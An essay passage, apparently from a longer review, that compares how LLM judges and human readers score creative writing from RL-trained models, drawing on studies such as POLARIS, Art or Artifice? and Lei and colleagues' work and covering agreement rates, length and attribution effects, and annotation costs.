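Rajendhran and colleagues print ten of the trained model's texts, each with scores from both readers and a machine score. GPT-5.4 scored the five texts from EQ-Bench Creative, so their machine scores are on the same scale.

| Story | GPT-5.4, out of 100 | First reader, out of 5 | Second reader, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dancer at a K-pop academy | 78 | 3 | 3 |
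| A naval officer addicted to opium | 76 | 3 | 3 |
| A midnight ritual on a burial mound | 66 | 4 | 2 |
| A hacker's first date | 65 | 4 | 4 |
| A conversation with a busker in Osaka | 65 | 4 | 3 |

Readers gave an average of 3 to the two stories GPT-5.4 scored highest, and 4 and 3.5 to the two it scored lowest. The team chose these five stories as illustrations, so they can't show how often judges and readers disagree, but the details suggest what they disagree about.

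GPT-5.4 gave the dancer's story 18 out of 20 for voice, but one reader thought it sounded like a doctor instead of a dancer and called it "dry and uninteresting". GPT-5.4 gave the story about the naval officer 17 out of 20 for coherence, while the readers gave it 2 and 4 out of 5. The judge isn't always more lenient than the readers, though. It gave the burial-mound story only 9 out of 20 for following the prompt, while the readers gave it 4 and 3 out of 5.

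Chakrabarty and colleagues found a more systematic disagreement in *Art or Artifice?* (2024). Experts applied 14 tests of creativity to 48 stories, some by professional writers and some by language models. The models' stories passed far fewer tests. When language models applied the same tests, none of their assessments correlated positively with the experts'. Those models date from 2023, and current ones may do much better, but the study shows that giving a model detailed criteria doesn't guarantee that it will judge as experts do.

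The table compares overall win rates among human readers in the POLARIS study with the two judges' expected win rates on EQ-Bench Creative, reported earlier.

| Opponent of POLARIS | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained 9B model | 86% | 80% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70% | 61% | 51.2% |

The readers favored POLARIS less than either judge did. This comparison is approximate because the readers scored whole texts from two benchmarks, while the judges compared texts one aspect at a time on one of those benchmarks.

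### Why readers and judges part

Disagreement among the readers could explain much of the difference. The two readers' overall scores differed by an average of 1.13 points on a scale that spans four points. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.36, where 1 is perfect. They agreed more about whether a text followed the prompt than about its atmosphere.

When readers disagree, win rates move towards 50%. Suppose that Gemini 3 Flash is right and POLARIS writes the better text for 86% of prompts. If each reader picks the better text 75% of the time, POLARIS's expected win rate is

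$$0.86 \times 0.75 + 0.14 \times 0.25 = 0.68$$

This is almost exactly the 67.5% the study found. The same calculation for Qwen3.5-27B gives 60%, which lies within the readers' interval of 41% to 61%. The POLARIS study therefore can't show that the judge overrated the trained model. Separating an inflated machine score from ordinary differences of taste would require more readers per text. But reader disagreement can't explain why Gemini rates the trained model more highly than Sonnet 5 does. Gemini's role in training is a more plausible explanation for that difference.

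The length of the texts also affects which model readers prefer. A passage of 450 words can show how well a writer controls sentences, but it leaves little room to contradict an earlier chapter or spoil an ending. On one benchmark, the coherence score GPT-5.4 gave POLARIS fell from 12.6 out of 20 on requests for up to 4,000 words to 10.9 on requests for 8,000 to 12,000. Studies of short passages miss faults that appear only in longer texts, so they favor models that write polished sentences. This affects both human readers and model judges, although a person who wants to read a novel will eventually notice the faults.

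Readers' preferences also depend on who they think wrote a passage. In *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*, Haverals and Martin (2025) showed people passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau and versions by GPT-4, sometimes with the labels swapped. Attributing a passage to a human raised people's preference for it by 13.7 percentage points, compared with 34.3 points for 13 language models on the same task.

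In comparisons of trained models, both texts usually come from machines, so a general dislike of machine writing should affect both about equally. But an annotator might favor the company's new model if they know which text it wrote and want it to win. Removing the names may not be enough, because a reader who has seen one model attach notes to every poem can recognize it the next time.

Judges and policies can also share biases that readers don't have, especially when both were trained from the same base model, as in Writing-Zero. A second judge from another company may have the same biases, so agreement between the two could be mistaken for independent confirmation. Only outside readers can test for this, and the POLARIS readers' complaints about insistent, overloaded prose are consistent with shared biases.

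### The defense of machine judges

GPT-5.4 gave nearly the same ranking all three times it scored a varied set of stories, whereas the two POLARIS readers often disagreed with each other. Supporters of machine judges point out that people are inconsistent too, but these results compare one model's repeated scores with the judgments of two different people. Consistency also doesn't show that a judge is good, since one that always prefers purple prose would be consistent.

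Model judges are also least consistent on pairs of stories they score similarly. Rajendhran and colleagues showed Gemini 3 Flash pairs of stories in both orders. It gave the same verdict both times for 99% of pairs when its own scores for the two stories were at least 60 points apart, but for only 52% when they were 5 to 15 points apart, about the rate expected by chance. Training most needs consistency on these close pairs, because drafts from one policy will often score that similarly.

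Another argument is that judges agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. Lei and colleagues' result for Qwen-Plus, the judge they used to train their models, seems to support this. Five annotators compared each of 300 pairs of texts, and Qwen-Plus matched the majority verdict on 75% of them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched 82%, DeepSeek-R1 76% and GPT-4o 70%.

The annotators' agreement with each other was 0.69 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, so it isn't on the same scale as the judge's 75%. If the annotators had used only two labels, equally often, a kappa of 0.69 would mean that two of them gave the same verdict about 85% of the time. Each would then match the majority of readers about 92% of the time, well above the judge's rate. These conversions are rough because the annotators could also declare ties, but accounting for ties probably wouldn't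 close the gap.

The instructions to the annotators also limit how far the result generalizes. After a trial round, Lei and colleagues asked them to focus on correct content and proper use of source materials. These priorities make sense for a legal memo, but they are also among the easier things for a judge and a person to agree on. The figure of 0.75 is therefore little evidence of how well the two would agree on whether a story is moving or an ending is surprising.

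Cost is the strongest argument for using machine judges to supply the reward. Together, the two POLARIS readers spent about 26 hours reading 60 texts each and earned $650, or about $5.40 per reading. Training produced roughly 6,400 drafts. At the same rates, having one person read each draft would cost about $35,000 and take 1,400 hours, while the machine judge cost about $60.

The argument is much weaker for the final test, which needs far fewer readings. Six hundred prompts could be enough to settle whether Writing-R1 beats its scalar-reward version. That would require 1,200 readings, one for each text, and cost about $6,500 at the POLARIS rate.
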